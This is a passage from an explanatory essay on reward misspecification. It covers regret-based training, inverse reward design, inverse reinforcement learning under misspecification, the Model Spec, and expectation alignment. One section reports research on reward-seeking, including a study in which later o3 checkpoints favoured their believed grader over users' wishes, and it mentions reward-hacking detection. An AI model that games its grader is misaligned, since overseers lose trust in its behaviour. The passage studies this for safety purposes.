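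The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so if the original mix had none, training could not correct the proxy goal. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could learn the intended goal even from a mix with no distinguishing levels. The method therefore requires a simulator that can generate the unusual situations the agent will meet, though the designer need not know in advance which ones those are.

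### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

The second theorem assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in unusual cases like these, as with Alice's robot and the lava.

Suppose the programmer rewards the mouse for reaching the dish, because the cheese was on the dish in every level the programmer looked at. In levels where the cheese and the dish are apart, this reward is wrong. With ordinary training, the mouse could learn to seek either one. In minimax regret training, the adversary selects levels where they are apart, and the mouse is trained to go to the dish every time. If those levels make up 0.1% of the original mix and the adversary raises their share to 50%, the programmer's mistake has 500 times as much weight in training.

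The small-error argument from earlier bounds the agent's regret under the intended goal. If the training reward is off by at most $\eta$ in the total value it assigns to any policy in any level, a policy with a regret of at most $\epsilon$ under that reward has a regret of at most $\epsilon + 2\eta$ under the intended goal. In the dish example, $\eta$ is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is useless. Regret-based training therefore reduces the risk of learning the wrong goal from a good reward, but increases the agent's exposure to rare mistakes in the reward itself.

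Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that later methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels. The adversary would then choose both a level and a candidate reward, which would combine their method with Regan and Boutilier's. But the smallest achievable regret would no longer be zero, because a mouse that cannot tell whether its designer wants the cheese or the dish has no policy that is best for both goals. The designer could inspect the levels with the highest remaining regret and correct the reward there before training continues.

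### Varied training and reward-seeking

An adversary who keeps finding new levels makes training more varied, and more varied training may make a different wrong goal more likely to emerge. That goal is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that. *Physics of RL* proposes this link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis and explores it in a toy mathematical model.

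Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can be reinforced only ten times, but a general strategy of seeking reward can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

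This is consistent with the second theorem, which does not protect against reward-seeking. The adversary measures regret by the training reward, so an agent that successfully seeks that reward has no regret in any level. Where the reward is correct, the agent also does what the designer intended, so its behavior does not reveal which goal it has. The two goals lead to different behavior only where the grader makes a mistake or the agent believes that the grader rewards something else.

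Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used this last possibility to look for the tendency in a real system. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained each version further on artificial documents that led it to believe its grader preferred one behaviour and its users or developers preferred another. Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that without such a conflict, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Versions from later in the run more often did what they believed the grader preferred.

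The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking in a large language model. It doesn't show that variety is the cause, because the later versions had more training. A direct test would train several copies of one model for the same length of time on narrower and wider ranges of tasks, then compare how often each sides with its grader. The experiment could also choose tasks by regret, to test whether the method that kept the mouse from seeking the corner makes a language model more likely to seek reward.

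## Reading a stated goal as evidence of the intended one

A shopkeeper who says "clear the storeroom" has told the robot something about what she wants, even though she didn't mention breakages. How much the robot can infer depends on which storerooms she had in mind. If she tried the instruction only in a room full of tinned food, her satisfaction with the result is no evidence that she would accept breakages in a room full of glass. Similarly, Alice's trials on lawns and paths gave no evidence of her preferences about lava.

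Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this reasoning into an inference method called *inverse reward design*. The robot works backwards from the reward function it received to what the designer may have wanted. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour they value in the environment they have in mind. People interpret language in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

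### The likelihood and the posterior

Describe a route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the value of the route is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, the sum of each weight times its feature. Write $w^*$ for the intended weights, $\tilde w$ for the stated ones, and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, meaning the world the designer had in mind. When the robot pursues $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, it collects the features $\tilde\phi$ on average. The probability that the designer states $\tilde w$ is then

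$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

The product $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi$ is the true value of the behaviour that the stated weights cause. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. At $\beta = 0$ every reward function is equally likely, and at a high $\beta$ the designer almost always writes one that leads to the best behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief about each candidate $w$:

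$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi_v)\,dv$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it received a goal. The integral runs over all weights $v$ the designer could have stated, and $\tilde\phi_v$ holds the features the robot would have collected by pursuing $v$ in $\tilde M$.

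Dividing by the normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ compares the behaviour the designer chose with the alternatives, so a candidate goal can't become more credible just by placing a high value on everything. For example, adding 100 to the value of every route multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the posterior doesn't change.

This constant is hard to compute because it covers every reward function the designer might have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find $\tilde\phi_v$ for each one. It also differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares them.

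Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited set of reward functions, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up the results. The second replaces the alternative reward functions with all possible routes. This amounts to acting as if the designer had demonstrated the behaviour $\tilde\phi$ about $\beta$ times, then applying *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it assumes.

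### A small case with lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with four steps of dirt and one with two steps of grass. Each step adds the weight of its terrain to the robot's score, and dirt has a weight of −1. The designer can state a weight of −3 or −1 for grass, and she gives lava a weight of 0 because she hasn't thought about it. She states −3 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores −4 under the stated goal, while the grass route scores −6. The candidates for her intended goal combine a grass weight of −3 or −1 with a lava weight of −10, 0 or +1. These six combinations are equally likely at first.

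Let $\beta = 1$. If the intended grass weight is −3, the probability that she states a weight of −3 is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, about 0.88. If it is −1, the grass route is worth −2, and the probability is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2})$, about 0.12. The robot therefore becomes 88% sure that the grass weight is −3. Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight doesn't enter either calculation, and each possible lava weight keeps its prior probability of one third. Raising $\beta$ to 3 would make the robot 99.8% sure about grass but would not change its beliefs about lava.

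Now the robot moves to a map where the short way crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses six cells of dirt:

| Lava weight | Short way | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +1 | −1 | −6 |

A robot that takes the stated goal literally drives through the lava. So does one that averages over the posterior, because the short way's average value of −5 is higher than the detour's value. A robot that uses maximin takes the detour, and so does one that uses minimax regret, since the detour's largest regret is 5 and the short way's is 6. To stay out of the lava, the robot needs the inference, a cautious decision rule, and a prior that includes a bad enough lava weight. If the lowest weight in the prior were −3, the short way would be worth at least −5, and a robot using maximin would take it too.

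### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world based on the example of Alice and her robot. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often robots entered lava, comparing those that used inverse reward design and a cautious planner with one that took the stated reward literally.

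In two simple tests, the robot was given ready-made features for the terrain. The first tested for side effects, using a lava feature that never appeared in training. The second used two sensors whose readings always matched in training, so a reward based on either one would have produced the same behaviour. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot headed for cells that both sensors classified as the target.

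In two harder tests, the robot observed no terrain features, only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one test, the researchers took 1,000 examples of the known terrains and fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers. In the other, they built a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to those labels.

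The paper reports the rates of entering lava only in a bar chart. In the simple tests, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava and the deceptive cells. The results with raw observations were similar, even though nobody had built a lava detector. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier has to give each lava cell one of three familiar labels, so it has a fair chance of labeling at least one as the target. Inference is also harder because the robot reasons about terrain that the classifier has already sorted.

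The cautious planner in these tests drew a set of weights from the posterior and applied maximin to them. It did best with maximin's zero point set at the average features from training. The researchers also compared choosing the worst sampled weights once for the whole route with choosing them again at every step. Choosing at every step was substantially more robust, although it lets the worst case combine goals that no single person holds.

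Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling is the reason. Suppose lava and swamp are both unfamiliar and both really worth −10 per cell. One sampled goal gives lava −10 and swamp 0, and another gives lava 0 and swamp −10. A route that crosses one cell of each is worth −10 under either goal, so a robot that takes the worst case over whole routes prefers it to a detour worth −15. Taking the worst case at each step gives −20, the route's true value, so the robot takes the detour. The whole-route method works only if a single sample gives every dangerous terrain a low weight. If each of four terrains independently gets a very low weight in one sample out of ten, only one sample in 10,000 gives all four a very low weight. A robot that could compute its posterior exactly would have less need to take the worst case at each step.

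### What the robot assumes about its designer

The method can only find the intended goal if the prior includes it or something close to it. Lavaland's rewards are linear in the features, which works when there is one feature for each terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a linear reward would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. In their illustrations, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, a mixture of red and green light. A linear reward that penalizes red and green must penalize yellow even more, so it cannot lead the robot to avoid lava and grass while seeking the target. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the linear restriction and allows any set of intended rewards for which the robot can approximate a posterior, but somebody still has to choose a set that contains the right goal.

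The robot must also know which environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer never thought about lava, but the robot believes that she tested it on the map with the lava short cut and could have stated a lava weight of either 0 or −10. The robot would treat her weight of 0 as a deliberate choice. The probability it assigns to an intended weight of −10 would fall from 33% to about 0.1%, and a planner that sampled a hundred goals would probably never draw one with that weight. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that the stated goal is independent of the environment once the intended goal is fixed. If a designer writes rewards without a particular environment in mind, good behaviour in one environment doesn't explain why she chose them.

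The model also assumes that the designer's mistakes are independent, but real mistakes may be biased in one direction. For example, all nine self-driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked tolerated far too many crashes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study biased errors. They also planned to test the model on human subjects, since in Lavaland they wrote or randomly drew the stated rewards themselves.

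Even if all these assumptions hold, a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The posterior leaves the robot equally uncertain about both, so it can't tell them apart without new information.

### Small errors in the model of a person

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a similar model of how people's wishes lead to their actions, and theorists have worked out what happens when that model is wrong. The simplest model assumes that the person acts optimally. Another assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(a))$, where $Q(a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards.

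Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in these models still lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. The optimality model tolerates no errors, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Neither tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of each action's effects. Even a perfect model of the person cannot guarantee a reward that still works after the environment's dynamics change, which is a reason to keep a distribution over goals, as inverse reward design does.

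Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. They had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would be enough. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

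The earlier example of reward shaping helps explain why. Its extra reward for clearing the room and its later deductions cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so a robot that assumes 0.9 cannot tell from the shopkeeper's behaviour whether her reward includes them. If she actually uses 0.91, they add up to about −0.56. If they were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel out at 0.9 but add up to about −556 at 0.91, which would outweigh almost any reason for clearing the room. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

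They also proved that, for any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an almost completely wrong reward. Suppose the shopkeeper chooses Fast over Careful 50.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of the time in the robot's sample. The robot will infer the reverse preference. If she is nearly indifferent, this does her almost no harm, and the distance measure exaggerates the problem because it ignores the size of the rewards. But someone with strong preferences who acts very erratically could also choose Fast 50.1% of the time, and then the mistake would be serious.

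These theorems concern what a method can guarantee. In practice, an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards might never infer the enormous extras in the shaping example. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards for this reason, though this could exclude the intended goal. In their analysis, the common error of assuming the wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. They also mention that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that being wrong about the options a person chose from can be catastrophic. In inverse reward design, those options are the reward functions the designer could have written, and the normalising constant depends on all of them.

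The robot cannot easily avoid these problems by learning the person's habits and goals together. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both from a single set of behaviour, even by preferring simple explanations.

### Combining evidence about the goal

More evidence can help if the sources agree. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several training environments instead of searching for one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies the inverse reward design likelihoods, assuming the designer wrote each reward independently, given the intended goal. Suppose the designer in the lava example also writes a reward for the map with the lava shortcut, again choosing between lava weights of 0 and −10. She picks −10, which sends the robot on the detour. With $\beta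 = 1$, the probability that she wants a lava weight of −10 rises from 33% to 98%.

Multiplying likelihoods works badly when the sources contradict each other. Suppose one source gives an estimate of 0 for a weight and another gives 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The product of the two normal distributions is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The robot is then more certain of the weight than it would be with either source alone, even though values near 5 are extremely unlikely according to both.

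Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in to temptation. At least one source is misleading, so they want the robot to become less certain. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, draws each candidate goal as follows:

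1. Pick a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each of which pursues the first source's reward with probability $b$ and the second's otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set.

Repeating this gives a distribution over goals. Every goal in it leads to behaviour whose average features are a mixture of those the two original rewards produce. For example, if both rewards lead the robot to use soap when washing dishes, so does every goal in the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, judged by the intended goal, following any goal in the distribution is no worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. This gives no protection if both rewards are badly wrong.

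A variant, MIRD-IF, assumes that errors affect individual weights, so it also considers goals that take some weights from one source and some from the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two methods in a small cooking world where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One source gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. The robot avoided actions that would rule out goals it still considered possible. With the original method, it made dough, which could still become cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour, because the right goal might give both cake and toast a weight of 0 and so favour pasta. Which choice is better depends on whether one source is entirely right or each contains separate errors.

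In another test, one source rewarded only toast, with a weight of 1, and the other rewarded only cake, with weights from 0.01 to 0.7. Both methods compare the behaviour that rewards produce, so they were less likely than the alternatives to favour a source simply for its larger weight. They occasionally left the robot doing nothing when it should have made dough. The methods also require a world small enough to list every state, and each sampled goal requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning.

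### Language models and the October 2026 Model Spec

Recent research applies related inference to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) cites inverse reward design and proposes a Bayesian framework for checking and refining a model's objectives. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Both study the goal that training produced, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer what the designer wanted. Developers can read a language model's output probabilities directly, which avoids one source of error that arises in studying people, but they must still assume how those probabilities relate to a reward.

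AI companies also give their models written guidance on interpreting instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, introduces a revised public description of how the company's models should behave. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. A new subsection covers what models can learn from conversations, memories and other context, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

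*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Spec warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases their author didn't foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. For example, a model can tell a user that they may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI, including the Spec itself.

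OpenAI's Model Spec resembles inverse reward design in treating an instruction as evidence, but it is a policy and does not specify a set of candidate goals, a likelihood or an error rate. OpenAI has tested how well its models follow an earlier version by having an automated grader assess their responses against it. A high score means that the grader judged a response to comply with the written policy. To measure how well a model infers intent, researchers would need to compare its conclusions with what users intended. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little guidance on hard cases.

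An instruction can be hard to interpret when it predates the model's current abilities. Suppose a user told an assistant to "deal with my inbox" when it could only sort messages and draft replies. A user who would let it send anything and a user who wants to approve every message could both have given that instruction and been satisfied with the results. If the assistant later gains the ability to send email, the old instruction gives little evidence of whether the user wants it to send messages without approval, just as the lava-free map gave little evidence about lava.

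## Meeting human expectations when people misjudge the agent or the task

Alice's reward function failed in a world she hadn't thought about. People can also give a bad instruction because they are wrong about the agent or the task. Suppose the shopkeeper believes the robot can lift only one item at a time. She tells it to clear the storeroom and doesn't mention breakages, because a robot that works this way hardly ever breaks anything. In fact it can sweep whole shelves into crates, and it leaves her with a heap of broken glass. Her instruction would have worked well if the robot had been what she thought it was.

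In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) develop a theory of how people's false beliefs about the agent or the task lead to mis-specified goals. They start from what the person expects the agent to do and treat the reward function as the person's attempt to get that behavior.

### Expectations in two models

The theory uses two Markov decision processes with the same states and the same starting point. The *human model* describes how the person thinks the agent's actions work, and the *agent model* describes how they really work. The person's wishes form an *expectation set*. Each expectation names a group of states $S_e$ and limits how often the agent should visit them:

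$$\sum_{s \in S_e} f^\pi(s) \;\;\mathcal{O}\;\; k, \qquad f^\pi(s) = \sum_a f^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is one of $<, \le, =, \ge, >$, and $k$ is between 0 and 1, the range of visitation frequencies scaled to add up to one. "Break nothing" requires a frequency of 0 for every state that contains broken stock, and "Clear the room" requires a frequency above 0 for the cleared states.

Mechergui and Sreedharan don't suppose that people carry such numbers in their heads. Nor do they think people could simply hand over the list, because it would leave out whatever they wrongly consider impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. They then define three terms:

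- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks the agent might choose under it meets every expectation in the human model.
- A human-sufficient reward is *mis-specified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent model breaks at least one expectation there.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets every expectation in the agent model.

This sense of "mis-specified" is broader than the usual one. It covers a reward with several equally good policies if only one of them fails to meet the person's expectations, even when the agent picks another. It also covers cases where changing the reward would not have helped because no policy could have met the expectations. In that case, the agent should recognise that it cannot do what the person wants.

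### The two switches

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, an agent can press switch A, which leads to an unsafe end state, or switch B, which leads to a safe one. The agent's supervisor believes the reverse. She wants the safe state, so she writes a reward that favours A, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that favours B would have worked, but she would reject it because she believes B leads to the unsafe state.

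The paper uses this to prove that, for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is mis-specified. It concludes that looking for one true reward that holds in both models makes no sense, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design.

The example works only if the reward is for pressing the switches. Suppose the supervisor instead gives a reward of 1 for being in the safe state and 0 otherwise. In her model, the best policy presses A and reaches the safe state, so the reward is human-sufficient. In the agent model, the best policy presses B and also reaches the safe state, so the reward isn't mis-specified, even though she is confused about the switches.

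The definitions allow such a reward. They define visits to a state as the sum of the actions taken there, so a policy can visit the safe state only if that state has at least a nominal action, such as waiting, and a reward can attach to that action. Mechergui and Sreedharan's own experiments attach rewards to states. The two-switch example therefore doesn't prove the theorem as they state it.

The theorem is still true, and a different example proves it. Each morning the robot chooses routine A or routine B, and chance then determines whether it spends the day in the storeroom or the shop. The shopkeeper wants it in the storeroom on about half the days.

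| Routine | Days in the storeroom, as she believes | Days in the storeroom, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 50% |

She needs a reward that makes A best in her model, but the robot needs one that makes B best. Moving from A to B adds 40 percentage points of storeroom days in both models, so any reward for places or routines makes the same routine best in both. No reward can therefore satisfy her both in her model and in reality.

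This example needs an expectation with both an upper and a lower limit. Many tasks are simpler, with one state to reach and some others never to enter. If each model has a policy that achieves this, the same reward works for both models: 1 for the goal state, a large penalty for each forbidden state, and 0 elsewhere. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough penalty makes every one that ever enters a forbidden state worse than one that reaches the goal safely. All the tasks in Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments are of this kind, so their theorem doesn't apply to those tasks.

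Their practical point holds even without the theorem. A shopkeeper who thinks breakages are impossible has no reason to include a penalty for them in the reward, even though a reward with that penalty would serve her in both models. But this is a problem of inference, and inverse reward design could in principle address it by treating her mistaken model as the environment she had in mind.

### From a stated reward to questions

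Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm deals with two kinds of expectation. The person wants the agent never to enter certain *forbidden states*, and to visit certain *goal states* at least sometimes. The agent doesn't know which states these are, but it knows the human model and assumes the person expected it to follow an optimal policy.

The person accepted the stated reward, so every policy that is optimal for that reward in the human model must meet the person's expectations. The forbidden states must therefore be among those that none of these policies visits, and the goal states must be among those that all of them visit.

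Both lists include many states the person doesn't care about. Picking out the states with very high or very low rewards would be simpler but unreliable. People often add rewards as hints about how to do a task, and they ignore states they think the agent is certain to reach or certain to miss.

Linear programmes on the human model identify states that may be forbidden or may be goals. Let $V^*$ be the optimal value in that model. The constraint $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a) f(s,a) = V^*$ restricts the programmes to optimal policies. For each state, one programme maximises visits to the state, and if the maximum is zero, the state may be forbidden. Another checks whether any optimal policy avoids the state entirely, and if none does, the state may be a goal.

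The next programme uses the agent model. Write $\hat S^F$ for the candidate forbidden states and $\hat S^G$ for the candidate goal states. The agent solves

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{f,\,d}\quad & \sum_{i \in \hat S^F} d_i + \sum_{j \in \hat S^G} d_j \\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a f(s_i,a) = d_i \quad \text{for every } s_i \in \hat S^F \\ & \sum_a f(s_j,a) + d_j \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s_j \in \hat S^G \\ & d \ge 0, \quad f \in \mathcal{F} \end{aligned}$$

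where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of frequencies that some policy can produce in the agent model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Each $d$ measures how far the policy breaks one requirement. If all of them are zero, the agent has found a policy that satisfies the person whichever candidates matter. Otherwise, the positive ones indicate what to ask: "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit this state?" A yes turns the requirement into a fixed constraint, and a no removes it. The agent then solves the programme again, until it finds a policy, has no states left to ask about, or learns that no policy can meet the fixed constraints.

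The published formula has 0 in place of $\varepsilon$, and so does the fixed constraint for goal states that the person has confirmed. Frequencies are never negative, so even a policy that never reaches the goal meets such a constraint. This looks like a mistake, because Mechergui and Sreedharan write that $d$ becomes positive when the agent can't reach a candidate goal state, which can't happen with 0. A linear programme can't use a strict "greater than 0" constraint, so it needs a positive threshold. The threshold has to be tiny because, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that the agent passes through once, after fifty steps, has an unscaled frequency of only about 0.005.

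Suppose the shopkeeper sends the robot from the front door to the storeroom, with a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the storeroom. She knows a short route along the corridor and a longer one through the yard and a lane. In her model, every optimal policy uses the corridor, so the door, the corridor and the storeroom are candidate goal states, and the yard and the lane may be forbidden. She doesn't know that a delivery is blocking the corridor.

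With the published constraint, the robot can stand at the door forever. It enters no state that might be forbidden, every $d$ is zero, and it asks no questions. With a positive threshold, it can't meet all the requirements, so it asks whether it must use the corridor and whether it must avoid the yard and the lane. If she answers no each time, it can go the long way round. If she says it must keep out of the lane, it reports that it can't do the job.

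Even with the threshold, the programme can produce a policy that earns little of the stated reward, because its objective leaves that reward out. A robot that only occasionally sets off for the storeroom would still meet the requirements. An easy fix is to run another programme that maximises the stated reward among the policies that meet the requirements.

### Results in five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random layouts. The simulated person didn't know about a moving walkway, or was wrong about the obstacles, the usable doors, the terrain or the open paths. The robot had to reach one goal state and avoid some randomly chosen states. The table gives the mean number of questions for the smallest and largest grids, and the mean number of expectations broken by a baseline that the researchers based on inverse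 reward design.

| World | Grid | Questions asked | Expectations broken by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4 × 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4 × 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 5 × 5 | 1.4 | 1.42 |
| | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | 5 × 5 | 3 | 1.13 |
| | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 3 × 3 | 1.66 | 1 |
| | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

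Across all sizes, the mean number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, and the mean number of broken expectations ranged from 0.9 to 6. Even the highest mean number of questions covers only about 12% of the 121 cells in its grid. The slowest case took under four minutes. A second baseline, which chooses its questions by minimax regret, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

These comparisons don't show that expectation alignment is better than either rival idea. The first baseline skips the main step of inverse reward design, which is to work out how probable each candidate goal is. It gives every candidate goal state a high reward and every candidate forbidden state a negative one, then solves for the best policy. Many of those states don't matter to the person, and the baseline can't query the person to find out which ones do, whereas the new method can and always gets a true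 answer. The new method breaks no expectations, but its design guarantees this when the human model and the answers are correct, so the result is little evidence of how well it infers what people want.

The minimax-regret method failed because it first has to list a set of policies that grows exponentially, and the researchers had marked every feature of the world as unknown. The failure is a fair warning about how much computation the method needs, but it isn't evidence about the quality of its questions. A more useful comparison would count the questions asked by a robot that picks its conflicts at random, or would give the same answers to a full version of inverse reward design.

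The guarantee also depends on the robot knowing what the person believes. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the shopkeeper knows about the blocked corridor. It then assumes that she thinks the best route runs through the yard and the lane, and concludes that neither can be forbidden. Because of this error, it drives down the lane without asking, even if she would have told it not to.

In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan relax the assumption that the person predicts an optimal policy. The person may instead expect any policy whose value is high enough. A state is then possibly forbidden if at least one such policy avoids it, and possibly a goal if at least one visits it. This lengthens the lists of possible forbidden and goal states, so the robot may have to ask more questions, though the experiments don't measure how many more. The theory also doesn't cover simple mistakes, such as a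 bug in the reward code.

### What a person's plan reveals

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), studies a simpler problem in which no action's result depends on chance and the goal is a list of facts that should hold at the end. In its example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also explains the steps: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

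The plan is evidence about the goal, even though it is useless as instructions. The robot lists what would be true at the end if the plan succeeded in the user's model: the tea is ready, it contains good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The intended goal must be some part of this list. If the robot can make the whole list true in its own way, it doesn't need to ask the user anything. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time.

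The agent can get a useful answer by asking whether the user would mind tea made without water. It doesn't ask "Is tea all you need?" because the user would say yes, since people don't think to specify that tea should contain water.

To decide what to ask first, the robot considers how well each fact explains the plan. If $C$ counts the steps in a plan, $\pi^H$ is the user's plan, and $\hat\pi_x$ is the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and fact $x$, then

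$$P(x \text{ is part of the goal}) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_x)|\big)$$

A trip up a ladder is longer than necessary if the goal is to make any tea, but about the right length if the goal is to make good tea. The robot combines this probability with an estimate of how much the answer would help determine whether it can achieve the goal.

The researchers tested the method on 25 standard planning problems after removing one part of the goal from each. In 13 of them, the robot could achieve everything on the list and asked nothing. In one of the others, it asked about 29 of 55 possible questions on average, but in the five block-stacking problems, it asked nearly all of the three to eight possible questions.

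Expectation alignment needs a reward function but not a plan, and it handles chance and repeated visits. A plan gives the robot more information, since it shows one particular outcome the user had in mind. Both methods require knowing the user's beliefs about the robot.

### Doing what people expect to see

*Explicable planning* starts from the same two models but has a different aim. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a robot's plan by its distance from the nearest plan that the observer expects. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a plan is explicable if its cost in the human's model is close to the cost of the best plan in that model. In the formal problem in *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), the observer already knows the robot's goal.

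Explicable planning therefore tries to match the behaviour the user expects for a known goal, whereas goal alignment tries to achieve the outcome the user wants, by any means, when the goal is partly unknown. An explicable tea robot might take a slower route around the kitchen because the user expects it, while a goal-aligned robot could get the good leaves in a way nobody expected. Matching expected behaviour gives some protection against violating unstated wishes, since a robot that moves one item at a time, as the shopkeeper expects, won't sweep shelves into crates. But it may rule out a better method that she would have been happy with, and it doesn't help when the robot can't do what she expects.

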